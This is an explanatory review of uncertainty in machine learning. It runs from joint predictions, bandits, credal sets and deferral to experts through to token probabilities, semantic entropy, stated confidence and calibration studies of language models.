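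Joint predictions can matter even when nobody learns anything between choices. Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021), in *From Predictions to Decisions*, describe a service that recommends two films to a user who is equally likely to be one of two types. The first type is almost certain to enjoy film 1 and dislike film 2, and the second type has the opposite tastes. The first type has a 73% chance of enjoying film 3 and a 50% chance of enjoying film 4, and these chances are swapped for the second type. Averaged over the types, films 1 and 2 each have a 50% chance of being enjoyed, and films 3 and 4 each have a 62% chance. A service that ranks films by these averages recommends films 3 and 4, and the user dislikes both about 13% of the time. If it recommended films 1 and 2 instead, the user would almost certainly enjoy one of them.

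Wen and colleagues also prove that good joint predictions are sufficient for good decisions. If a reward between 0 and 1 depends on τ outcomes, and the joint prediction of those outcomes has an expected Kullback–Leibler divergence of d from the ideal one, then acting on the prediction gives an expected reward at most √(2d) below the best possible. With d = 0.02, the shortfall is at most 0.2. The prediction has to cover all the outcomes the decision depends on, so accurate predictions for single films don't guarantee this bound for a decision about a pair.

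In a multi-armed bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among K actions and sees only the result of the action it chose. Suppose that all but one of the actions pay out half the time, and that the remaining one pays out either always or never, with equal probability. The best policy is to try the unusual action once, then keep choosing it if it pays out and switch to another if it doesn't. An agent that knows only the marginal probabilities sees 0.5 for every action, so it chooses at random and needs a number of attempts roughly proportional to K to find the unusual one.

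They then analyse a form of Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one plausible set of payout rates from its beliefs and takes the action that is best under them. The agent's regret is the reward it loses compared with always taking the best action. Over T rounds,

regret ≤ √(½ K T log K) + (K/√(2τ) + √(2ε)) T

where τ is the number of rounds that the agent predicts jointly and ε is a limit on the error of those predictions. With ten actions, 10,000 rounds and perfect joint predictions of unlimited length, the regret is at most about 340, or 0.03 per round. If the joint predictions are poor, the second term grows in proportion to T, so the guarantee allows the same loss in every round however long the agent plays. The limit is loose, since making K/√(2τ) as small as 0.01 with ten actions would take joint predictions over 500,000 rounds.

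### Which methods predict jointly well

Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural Testbed*, measured joint predictions directly. They generated random two-class problems with two input features and drew the labels from randomly initialised networks. They trained each method on between 1 and 1,000 examples and measured its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true probabilities, both for one test label and for ten labels together. The table shows five of the seven methods, and lower divergence is better.

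| Method | One label | Ten labels together |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Random dropout | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Ensemble with random prior networks | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Sampling weights from the posterior | 0.122 | 0.947 |

With one label, the methods perform nearly the same, and their accuracies are all close to 79%. With ten labels, ordinary ensembles and dropout still do no better than a single network. Adding a fixed random network to each ensemble member, the remedy for unwarranted agreement among members, reduces the loss by about a quarter. The gain is largest with few training examples. Sampling weights from the posterior does best but needs orders of magnitude more computation.

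Osband and colleagues then tested the methods on bandit problems with 1,000 actions, each described by 50 numbers. They left out posterior sampling because it was too slow. After 50,000 rounds, an agent's regret was strongly correlated with its joint loss on ten labels but had no significant correlation with its loss on one label. The problems are artificial, and the tested networks have the same design as the ones that generated the data, but the ranking by joint loss held up when the researchers changed the width and activation function of the generating networks. This is the clearest evidence in favour of the critics, because methods with equally good probabilities made decisions of very different quality.

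Good joint predictions don't have to take much computation. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) adds a small network, with two layers of 15 units, to an ordinary one. The small network takes the ordinary network's last features and a random input, and each random input gives a different plausible prediction. On the same test problems, the combined network made better joint predictions than the other methods with less computation, and its marginal predictions were about as good.

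Some models that predict one outcome at a time can make joint predictions by simulating a sequence of outcomes. Mittal, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling*, studied transformers that train on many small datasets and can then continue a new one. In the ruler example, after 10 readings of the table, the next reading has a variance of 110, with 100 from noise and 10 from uncertainty about the length. The prediction for a single reading does not separate the two. If the model simulates a long run of further readings, each depending on the ones before, the noise averages out, and the mean of the run has a variance of about 10 across simulations.

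For the coins, the model needs only two steps. After one simulated head, the probability of another head should stay at 0.5 for the fair coin and rise to 1 for the trick coin. Mittal and colleagues found that simulating many steps consistently beat one-step predictions, both in bandits and in choosing which examples to label. An ordinary image classifier can't update on imagined labels this way, because its weights stay the same.

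### Choosing which examples to label

In active learning, a model helps select the examples that people label next. Selecting by entropy sends many ambiguous cases to the labellers. Mittal and colleagues give the example of medical testing, where the budget would go to people whose disease outcome is inherently uncertain instead of people about whom the model lacks data.

The usual alternative is to select by mutual information, the epistemic part of the entropy. The three coins have the same entropy, but the trick coin has the highest mutual information and the fair coin has the lowest. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues confirm that mutual information works better than entropy for active learning on the tasks they examined. But they also find that it is often a poor estimate of how much the model's uncertainty would fall with unlimited data,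 which is what people take it to measure.

The coin of unknown bias shows how both findings can be true. Its mutual information of 0.28 bits is the long-run reduction in entropy that a person with these beliefs should expect. But suppose the coin has two heads. Unlimited tosses would remove all 1 bit of its entropy, so the plain entropy would have been the better estimate of the long-run gain. The 0.28-bit estimate is wrong here because it relies on the person's beliefs about future tosses, which are unreliable when there has been little data. Bickford Smith and colleagues found errors of this kind in simple models that allowed exact calculation, and the errors shrank as data accumulated.

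They attribute the success of mutual information to the fact that labellers usually buy a few labels at a time, so the important quantity is how much the next label would reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters. In their simulations, mutual information estimated this short-run gain more accurately than the long-run gain. It is still not the ideal score, because a label can greatly reduce uncertainty about parameters that have little effect on the predictions anyone needs. Scores that target those predictions can do better.

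The epistemic estimate only has to rank examples well enough to choose the next ones, so 0.28 need not be the right amount. Critics of softmax sometimes make stronger claims for the estimate.

### Passing a case to a person

Chow's rule assigns a fixed loss to abstaining. Simeone mentions that we can instead score abstaining by the result of the decision by the person who receives the case. The loss then varies from case to case, so confidence alone is no longer enough to choose which cases to pass on.

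The model gives a probability of 0.5 to every X-ray in the two groups from earlier, the ambiguous scans and the clear ones that it cannot tell apart. A wrong answer has a loss of 1, and referring a scan to a specialist adds 0.1 to the loss. The specialist is also wrong on half of the ambiguous scans, so referring them raises the expected loss from 0.5 to 0.6. The specialist is wrong on only 5% of the clear scans, so referring them lowers it from 0.5 to 0.15. The model's confidence is the same for both groups, but the epistemic variance is higher for the clear scans.

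A person who sees only the same scan as the model can at best know the scan's true probability, p, so they can add at most the value of learning p. Even when epistemic variance is high, the person may not know p any better than the model does. Hullman and colleagues cite many studies, going back to Paul Meehl's work in the 1950s, in which statistical models on average outperformed human judges who had no additional information.

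People may also have information that the model lacks, such as how a patient described the pain, and can use it to improve on a prediction of 0.8 even when its variance is low. A calibrated probability can mislead them because it is right on average over all patients with the same scan, but not necessarily over those who also described the pain that way. Hullman and colleagues recommend combining the two sources into a prediction that is calibrated given both. For example, among cases where the model predicts 0.8 and the doctor predicts 0.6, the combined probability should match how often the outcome occurs.

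Hullman and colleagues also consider which kinds of uncertainty people can use. Someone who must act now, and has no information that the model lacks, can do no better than to act on a calibrated probability. If the person can wait for more information, a range of plausible probabilities helps them weigh the risk of acting now against the drawbacks of waiting. Hullman and colleagues think such a range may matter most to people who are liable for individual decisions, such as doctors. They accept the proofs that no loss function can train a model to report its epistemic uncertainty faithfully from single labels, but deny that this makes epistemic uncertainty useless. A doctor who is unsure about a treatment might also vary it among similar patients, to avoid being wrong about all of them.

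There is little evidence that people decide better with more elaborate displays of uncertainty. Most of the studies that Hullman and colleagues discuss tested conformal prediction sets, which list several possible labels. Some participants used the sets to check an answer they already had in mind and others to narrow down the options, while clinicians in interviews described using them to rule out dangerous conditions. The sets' biggest advantage over a list of the top labels with softmax values was 4 percentage points of accuracy, on unfamiliar images. These studies did not test reporting a variance, so they give only an indirect reason to doubt that it would help much.

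### Caution about the probability itself

In all these cases, epistemic variance matters because of what someone could learn or because outcomes are related. Some philosophers and economists think it should also matter for a single bet. John Maynard Keynes, in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), distinguished the probability of a conclusion from the weight of the evidence for it. He compared an urn known to hold equal numbers of black and white balls to one whose proportions are unknown. The probability of drawing white is one half for either urn, but the weight is greater for the first. Keynes was unsure how far weight should affect decisions.

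Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) showed that many people act on uncertainty about a probability. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, since the first requires red to be more likely than black and the second requires the opposite. People seem to prefer the bets whose chances they know, 1/3 for red and 2/3 for "black or yellow".

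In *Unreliable Probabilities, Risk Taking, and Decision Making* (1982), Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin turned this preference into a rule. In their example, Miss Julie is invited to bet on three tennis matches. She knows that the players in the first are evenly matched, and she knows nothing about the players in the second. In the third, she has heard that one player is far better than the other, but not which one. She gives each player a probability of one half of winning, but it seems reasonable for her to bet on the first match and refuse the other two. They proposed that she consider every probability that her information makes reliable enough, then choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest, which is the same worst-case rule that Simeone's cautious agent follows.

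A set of this kind is now usually called a credal set. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) defines it as a closed, convex set of probability distributions, which gives each event a lower and an upper probability. For a classifier, someone has to decide how wide the set should be. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, base it on the training examples whose features resemble the new input. Each example counts for between 0 and 1, depending on how close it is, and e is the sum of these counts. If p̂ is the share of the sum belonging to each class, the set contains every distribution p with

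KL(p̂ ‖ p) ≤ log(1/α) / e

where α sets how implausible a distribution must be before they exclude it. With α = 0.15, the set is roughly a 95% confidence interval. The table applies it to the treatment decision, with 80% of the similar patients successful.

| Similar patients (e) | Range for the chance of success | Lowest expected value of treating |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.503 to 0.963 | −0.99 |
| 100 | 0.715 to 0.870 | −0.14 |
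| 1,000 | 0.775 to 0.824 | +0.10 |

A doctor who follows the worst-case rule would start treating once the data included about 270 similar patients. With the wider set from Simeone's notes, which relies on a finite-sample guarantee, the doctor would need almost 900. The choice of set can therefore determine whether the doctor treats, and neither the data nor the rule determines which set to use.

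Löhr and colleagues combine this with a second kind of caution, which focuses on the worst share τ of the losses instead of the average loss. When α and τ are both 1, their rule minimises ordinary expected loss. As τ approaches zero, the rule guards against the worst outcome that the set allows. As α approaches zero, it guards against the worst outcome of all. In tests on classification, shifted data and reinforcement learning, the method avoided catastrophic decisions with only a small drop in average performance.

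### Whether such caution is coherent

Defenders of expected utility reply that this caution is a mistake. Howard Raiffa pointed out in 1961 that anyone who dislikes betting on an urn of unknown composition can toss a fair coin to choose the colour. The chance of winning is then one half whatever the urn contains, the same as with the known urn, so there is no reason to pay more for the known one. Simeone similarly notes that choosing actions at random can improve the guaranteed result under worst-case rules. Randomising never helps an agent that maximises expected utility.

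A second objection is that a cautious agent can contradict its own plans. Suppose that a correct bet in Ellsberg's problem wins 1. The agent chooses "black or yellow", whose expected value is 2/3 whatever the proportions, over "red or yellow", whose worst-case expected value is 1/3. It then hears that the drawn ball is not yellow. Its bet now wins only if the ball is black, which might have no chance, while the chance of red is at least 1/3. By the worst-case rule, the agent would now pay up to 1/3 to switch to the bet it rejected. If it had heard that the ball was yellow, the two bets would have been equally good. An agent that foresaw this would pay not to hear the announcement, whereas free information never harms an agent that maximises expected utility.

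The worst-case rule can also prevent learning. In the second clinic, where p is 0.6 or 1.0, treating until the first failure loses 1.5 on average in the worst case, while never treating loses nothing. A doctor who follows the rule therefore never treats anyone, and gives up an expected gain of 49 to avoid an expected loss of 1.5.

Defenders of caution have an answer to each of these objections. An agent can choose a complete plan at the start, including what to do after each announcement, and keep to it. It would then stay with "black or yellow", and the announcement could do no harm, but the agent must sometimes refuse a switch that looks better at the time. Sets of probabilities also do not expose an agent to a certain loss. If the agent thinks an event has a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, it can pay at most 0.4 for a bet that pays 1 if the event happens, and sell the same bet for at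 least 0.6. No combination of these trades is certain to lose money, although the agent will pass up some favourable bets at prices in between.

The clinic's failure to learn comes from its particular rule, not from using a set of plausible values for p. Another rule, minimax regret, compares each policy with the best policy for each plausible p and chooses the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. Never treating falls short by 100 if p is 1.0. Treating until the first failure falls short by at most 1.5, so this rule selects it.

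The strongest answer is that coherent beliefs can be inaccurate, and expected utility theory does not provide a way to form accurate ones. Simeone shows how a set can help. If 80% of 1,000 similar patients recovered, the estimated value of treating is +0.2, but with a large sample the true value falls below such an estimate about half the time. The lowest value over his set is only +0.01. With a probability of at least 95% over the samples the clinic might have drawn, the true value of the chosen action is no lower than the figure calculated this way. This guarantee assumes that future patients come from the same population as the 1,000. Under that assumption, a clinic that has to promise a result to someone else needs the lower figure, even if it would treat the same patients based on the 0.8 alone.

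## Token probabilities in language models

In the example of the two clinics, 0.8 is the probability that a treatment works. A language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, also ends in a softmax, but its softmax gives probabilities for the next piece of text.

### What the probabilities refer to

Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, the softmax assigns a probability to every token in the model's vocabulary. Vocabularies typically have between 50,000 and 150,000 tokens, according to *Out of the Black Box* (Chen, Didisheim and Somoza, 2026). A decoding procedure picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model then repeats the calculation for the next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

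Token probabilities describe which text is likely to come next, not which claims are true. If people often repeat a false claim, a model that predicts their writing well will give that claim a high probability.

A low probability is also hard to interpret. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.4, "It's Paris" 0.3, "The capital of France is Paris" 0.2 and "Lyon" 0.1. The most probable answer has a probability of only 0.4, although the answers naming Paris total 0.9. An answer's probability also falls with length, so an answer of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of 0.12. Averaging over the tokens corrects for length, but not for the number of ways to say the same thing.

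Uncertainty about wording is aleatoric, since learning more about the subject would not help to predict the wording. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) points out that a low token probability can therefore mean either that the model lacks the answer or only that the answer can be worded in many ways.

If the model must answer with a single token, such as A, B, C or D, the wording problem disappears and the softmax works like an ordinary classifier's.

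### The digits of pi

Johnson and colleagues built a task in which wording and knowledge vary separately. Each query asks about one digit of pi, and the correct response is a true statement drawn at random from a fixed set of phrasings. For a 7, it might be "That is 7" or "Sure, it's an odd number". One response in a hundred is instead "Reply hazy, try again", whatever the digit. They trained a small language model from scratch on queries that were each followed by two independent responses. Early digits came up much more often in training than late ones, so the model could learn the early ones but had to guess many of the others.

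To score a response y, they compute its probability twice, first as the first response and then as the second response after y itself. The score is the ratio

p(y) / p(y given y)

The wording is equally hard to predict in both copies of the response, so its effect cancels out. But if the model has not learned the digit, the first copy gives the model information about the digit, and the second copy becomes more probable. The table shows the ratio for a perfectly calibrated model, using the task's phrase frequencies. If the model has not learned the digit, it treats all ten digits as equally likely.

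| Response | Has the model learned the digit? | p(y) | p(y given y) | Ratio | Chance of being false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That is 7" | Yes, it is a 7 | 0.043 | 0.043 | 1 | 0 |
| "That is 7" | No | 0.004 | 0.043 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| "That is an odd number" | No | 0.017 | 0.035 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "Reply hazy, try again" | No | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1 | 0 |

The hazy reply has a lower probability than the statement about odd numbers, but it is never false, and the ratio reflects this.

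The ratio also gives a limit on false statements. Among the queries that the model treats alike, let P be the true probability of the response y. By the pair identity from the section on repeated labels, p(y given y) equals E[P²]/E[P], so the ratio equals E[P]²/E[P²]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is never more than the share of queries for which P is above zero. Therefore

chance of a false statement ≤ 1 − ratio

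A system that responds only when the ratio is at least 0.95 would make false statements at most 5% of the time if its predictions of pairs are calibrated. A statement counts as false here only if the source of the training data would never make it, so the 5% limit does not cover a myth that the source sometimes repeats.

Johnson and colleagues sampled 120 statements for each of the first 3,000 digits. When they grouped the statements by ratio, the share of false ones was generally slightly below the limit. Filtering by the ratio let the model give more responses, fewer of them false, than filtering by total probability, average token probability or agreement among sampled answers.

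Some of the measured ratios exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model. The proof assumes calibration, which is hard to achieve over all possible pairs of texts. Ratios between 1 and 2 usually belonged to correct statements. A few ratios were 10,000 or more, and most of those statements were wrong. Such high ratios tended to occur when the model's first response was improbable, garbled or incorrect and the model then predicted a more accurate second response instead of a repeat. For example, a response with a probability of 0.001 the first time and 0.0000001 the second time has a ratio of 10,000. Keeping only the statements with the highest ratios would therefore have selected some of the worst, so the researchers ranked statements by how close the ratio was to 1.

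The ratio also works for sequences of actions. In another test, a model learned to imitate experts crossing a grid with a frozen lake, where one of nine patches was unsafe. The experts always knew which patch it was, but the model saw it in only half of the episodes. When the patch was hidden, some of the model's sampled paths crossed it, which the experts never did. The ratio was low for possibly unsafe paths because one expert's crossing would be evidence that the route was safe, making a second crossing more likely. Rejecting paths whose ratio differed from 1 by more than 0.05 left the safe ones.

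These are small artificial tasks, and training needs two independent responses to each query. Ordinary text seldom provides them.

### Information in the raw probabilities

Even without correction, token probabilities help to identify wrong answers. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2025), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, gave multiple-choice questions to 15 chat-tuned models. The highest softmax probabilities were consistently miscalibrated, but among models that were good at the task, they were lower for wrong answers than for right ones. The more accurate a model was, the better its probabilities separated right from wrong answers, while accuracy had no correlation with calibration error. Plaut and colleagues therefore expect that, with current fine-tuning methods, the probabilities of better models will identify errors more reliably but won't be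 better calibrated. Letting models abstain when the probability was low improved their results, and choosing the threshold took only a little labelled data.

Chen and colleagues tested whether token probabilities are useful for trading. They asked GPT-4o whether each of 100,000 news items was good or bad for a company's share price. Allowing only two answers avoided the problem of different wordings for the same answer. The answer matched the share's movement that day 64.7% of the time in the fifth of items with the highest confidence, compared with about 51% in the fifth with the lowest.

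They then simulated buying shares after good overnight news and betting against shares after bad news. The Sharpe ratio in the table is the average return above that of a risk-free investment, divided by the volatility of the returns.

| News items used | Annual return above the risk-free rate | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All | 40% | 4.24 |
| High confidence | 50% | 5.15 |
| Low confidence | −10% | −0.39 |

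The loss in the last row is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The model's average confidence was no higher for news from before its training cutoff than for later news, which is some evidence that it had not memorised share prices from its training data. Chen and colleagues use only the ranking of the probabilities, because language models often give probabilities that are too extreme.

Neither study needs to separate the two kinds of uncertainty, because abstaining from a question or skipping a trade depends only on the total.

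### Grouping answers by meaning

For free-text answers, researchers can remove the effect of wording by sampling several answers and grouping those that mean the same thing. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced one such method, semantic entropy, in 2023. It groups two answers together if a separate language model judges that each implies the other, and the score is the entropy of the groups. In the capital of France example, the entropy is 1.85 bits over the four wordings but only 0.47 bits over the two cities.

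The share of the largest group, here 0.9, can serve as a confidence score. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested the calibration of this score on four sets of questions, using models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. It was reliably well calibrated for base models, which have only learned to predict text, when they answered in a word or a sentence. It was not reliably calibrated after reinforcement learning turned the models into assistants, or when they reasoned step by step before answering.

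Nakkiran and colleagues explain this with an argument about the training loss. Suppose that on some set of questions, a base model's largest group has an average share of 70%, but its answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its loss by making every wording of its most likely answer slightly less probable on those questions. Training should find this improvement if it is easy to learn, which requires the network to represent, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to reach each answer. This may be difficult with step-by-step reasoning, because the answer depends on text the model has not yet written. Nakkiran and colleagues proved one part of this argument and weaker versions of the others.

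Grouping answers by meaning introduces its own errors. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) gives the example of "in the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century". The first implies the second, but the second doesn't imply the first, so they count as different answers even though both can be right.

### Questions with several right answers

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning, but some questions have several good answers. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber et al., 2025) contrasts asking which hormone is missing in type 1 diabetes, where the only answer is insulin, with asking which drug to prescribe for type 2, where a doctor might choose any of several. An accurate model should give varied answers to the question about type 2.

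One definition of epistemic uncertainty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's distribution over meanings from the true one. If a question has only one right answer, this is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that answer. When semantic entropy is high, no answer has a high probability, including the right one, so epistemic uncertainty must be high. Low entropy usually means low epistemic uncertainty if the model is accurate on average.

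This link no longer holds when a question can have several right answers. Whatever distribution a model gives to K meanings, it may be exactly right, and then the epistemic uncertainty is zero. But the only right answer may instead be the meaning with the lowest probability, which is at most 1/K, and then the epistemic uncertainty is at least log K. Any score calculated from the model's distribution is the same in both cases, like the forecast of 0.5 for the three coins.

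To test this on real questions, Tomov and colleagues estimated true distributions by counting how often Wikipedia states each answer. For example, the components of the fire triangle have shares of 0.35 for heat, 0.36 for fuel and 0.29 for oxygen. They tested six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and measured how often each score correctly ranked two questions by epistemic uncertainty, where 0.5 is chance. The table gives the range across the models. The ensemble consists of three different language models, and the probe is a small network that takes the model's internal state as input before the model answers.

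| Score | One right answer (TriviaQA) | Several right answers (MAQA) | Ambiguous questions (AmbigQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Mutual information in an ensemble | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Probe of the internal state | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

All of the scores did much worse when there were several right answers. Part of the drop may come from the strict definition of epistemic uncertainty. A model that always recommends metformin for type 2 diabetes is always correct, but it counts as badly wrong here because its answers don't vary in the same proportions as Wikipedia's. But the proof doesn't depend on these proportions, and it applies to larger models too.

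One way to separate the uncertainties is to vary the question instead of the model. The method in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) generates several clarified versions of a question and samples answers to each. Suppose the question is "When did the war end?" and each clarified version names one of two wars. If the model always gives the same year for each war, all of the entropy comes from the difference between the two readings, and the method counts it as aleatoric. If the years still vary after the question names the war, the method counts the remaining entropy as epistemic. The mutual information between answers and readings is therefore the aleatoric part, whereas in an ensemble the mutual information between answers and models is the epistemic part. Clarification does not help with the type 2 diabetes question, which is already clear, so the method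 would wrongly count the variety of correct drugs as epistemic uncertainty.

Information about ambiguity is useful even when it isn't fully separated from other sources of uncertainty. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that adding a signal of question ambiguity improved error prediction for every model and dataset tested.

Other researchers doubt that the aleatoric and epistemic categories are enough. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) cites an argument that their definitions contradict each other in open-ended conversations, and instead distinguishes ambiguity in the input, gaps in knowledge and randomness in decoding. Comparing many versions of a large model is also difficult. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) reports that calculating the mutual information between answers and parameters is impractical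 for models of this size, and uses an approximate variance instead. *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (2026) proposes estimating epistemic uncertainty with small draft models, which need less computation.

### Looking inside the model

Sampling cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a mathematics question on which a small model's sampled answers agreed on a wrong result. Semantic entropy was low, but the network's internal state was close to a direction associated with uncertainty. Liang and colleagues argue that information is lost at each step from the internal state to token probabilities to meanings, so the internal state can show uncertainty that the sampled answers do not.

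This is one example, from a model with half a billion parameters. Tomov and colleagues' probes could also access the internal state, and they did little better than the other scores when there were several right answers. An untested proposal from 2026 is to look for epistemic uncertainty in internal features that the training loss does not affect, in the hope that training has not distorted them. Nobody has yet shown that such features exist in large models or that they measure ignorance.

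### Stated confidence

Users can also ask a model how confident it is. In principle, words can distinguish "the coin is fair" from "I know nothing about this coin", which a single probability of heads cannot do. But researchers usually ask for one number, the probability that the answer is right. At best this is a calibrated probability, which reflects total uncertainty.

Evidence conflicts on how good a signal stated confidence is. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) cites several studies for the view that it is often a better signal than token probabilities in models tuned on human feedback. But in Chen and colleagues' trading test, selecting news by stated confidence did not raise returns and gave a lower Sharpe ratio than using all the news. Stated confidence also depended on which answer the decoding procedure picked. For the same news item,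 it was 0.03 higher on average after "A" (positive) than after "B" (negative).

Training can make a model's stated confidence better calibrated. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (Jenane, Walha and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a model's sampled answers vary, converts this into a calibrated score, and uses reinforcement learning to train the model to state that score. The trained models were better calibrated than the alternatives, including on new tasks, and no longer needed repeated sampling to estimate their uncertainty. Because the target score is based on variation among the model's own answers, it can be misleading when a question has several right answers.

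Measurements on more capable models are mixed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested five frontier models on 300 prediction-market questions. All were overconfident, with calibration errors between 0.12 and 0.40, and only one did better than forecasting the base rate. Longer reasoning made calibration worse, as Nakkiran and colleagues also found for sampled answers.

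*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang et al., 2026) compares the probabilities that models report with exact true ones. It simulates peer review, company defaults and an audit of an AI system suspected of leaking a secret. In each case, the model reads a memo that leaves out some of the facts that determine the outcome. The researchers wrote the rules of the simulation, so they can calculate the true probability given the memo. For example, one memo describes a company with a default probability of 0.123.

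One study gave 16 models 25 example memos with outcomes and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence of their predictions from the true probabilities. Predicting 0.55 when the true probability is 0.24 gives a divergence of about 0.2. GPT-5.6 Terra was the most accurate on peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the most accurate on the other two tasks. More examples did not always help. On peer review, GPT-5.6 Luna's divergence rose from 0.199 with no examples to 0.411 with 50. Jev, a model built to output probabilities for decisions, improved from 0.248 to 0.203.

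This divergence is the quantity critics of softmax want, but only the researchers can calculate it. The models output one probability per memo, with no estimate of its error.

### Whether models act on their confidence

A calibrated probability is enough for a single choice only if the system acts on it. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues tested this on seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025). They got each model's probability for a future event from either its token probabilities or its stated confidence. They then showed the model the odds on a prediction market and told it to bet in line with its beliefs.

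Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.7 and the market price implies 0.4. A $100 bet on the event would pay $250 if it happened, so by the model's probability its expected payout is $175. A $100 bet against the event has an expected payout of $50. All but one of the models consistently chose the right side in a practice round with a fair coin, so most could do this kind of calculation. On the real questions, the models bet on the side favoured by their own probabilities at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet on the other side more than half the time.

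A model might reasonably move its estimate towards the market price after seeing it, which would explain smaller bets but not bets on the opposite side. The direction of the bets was also stable, with a correlation of about 90% between two versions of the task that called for different attitudes to risk. The bets therefore seem to depend on something that the measured probabilities did not capture.

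In a second test, the models answered trivia questions and were told they could use a reliable search tool, but only if they were unsure. Models generally searched moderately more often when their confidence was low, but searching was almost unrelated to Mistral's stated confidence and Llama's token probabilities. In a third test, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. Models were only moderately more likely to defend answers in which they had more confidence.

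Better-calibrated models were not reliably more consistent. The correlation between calibration and consistency averaged 0.17 across the tests, compared with 0.51 between accuracy and consistency. How confidence was measured also mattered. In the table, a consistency of 1 means that actions follow confidence perfectly.

| Source of the confidence | Calibration error | Consistency with actions |
|---|---|---|
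| Token probabilities | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Stated confidence | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 0.12 | 0.61 |

Stated confidence was much better calibrated than token probabilities but predicted the models' actions less well. Pal and colleagues suggest that the measurements may not capture what guides the models' behaviour, or that the models may have no fixed confidence to act on. The seven models are older than those in use at the end of 2026, so the gap may have changed.

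Even a model that used the search tool exactly when its confidence was low would not be using it ideally. A model asked to name one component of the fire triangle might answer heat, fuel or oxygen with about equal probability. Its confidence in any one answer would be low, but a search would not help because all three are right. The decision to search should depend on how much a search could improve the answer, which is the value of information from the previous section.
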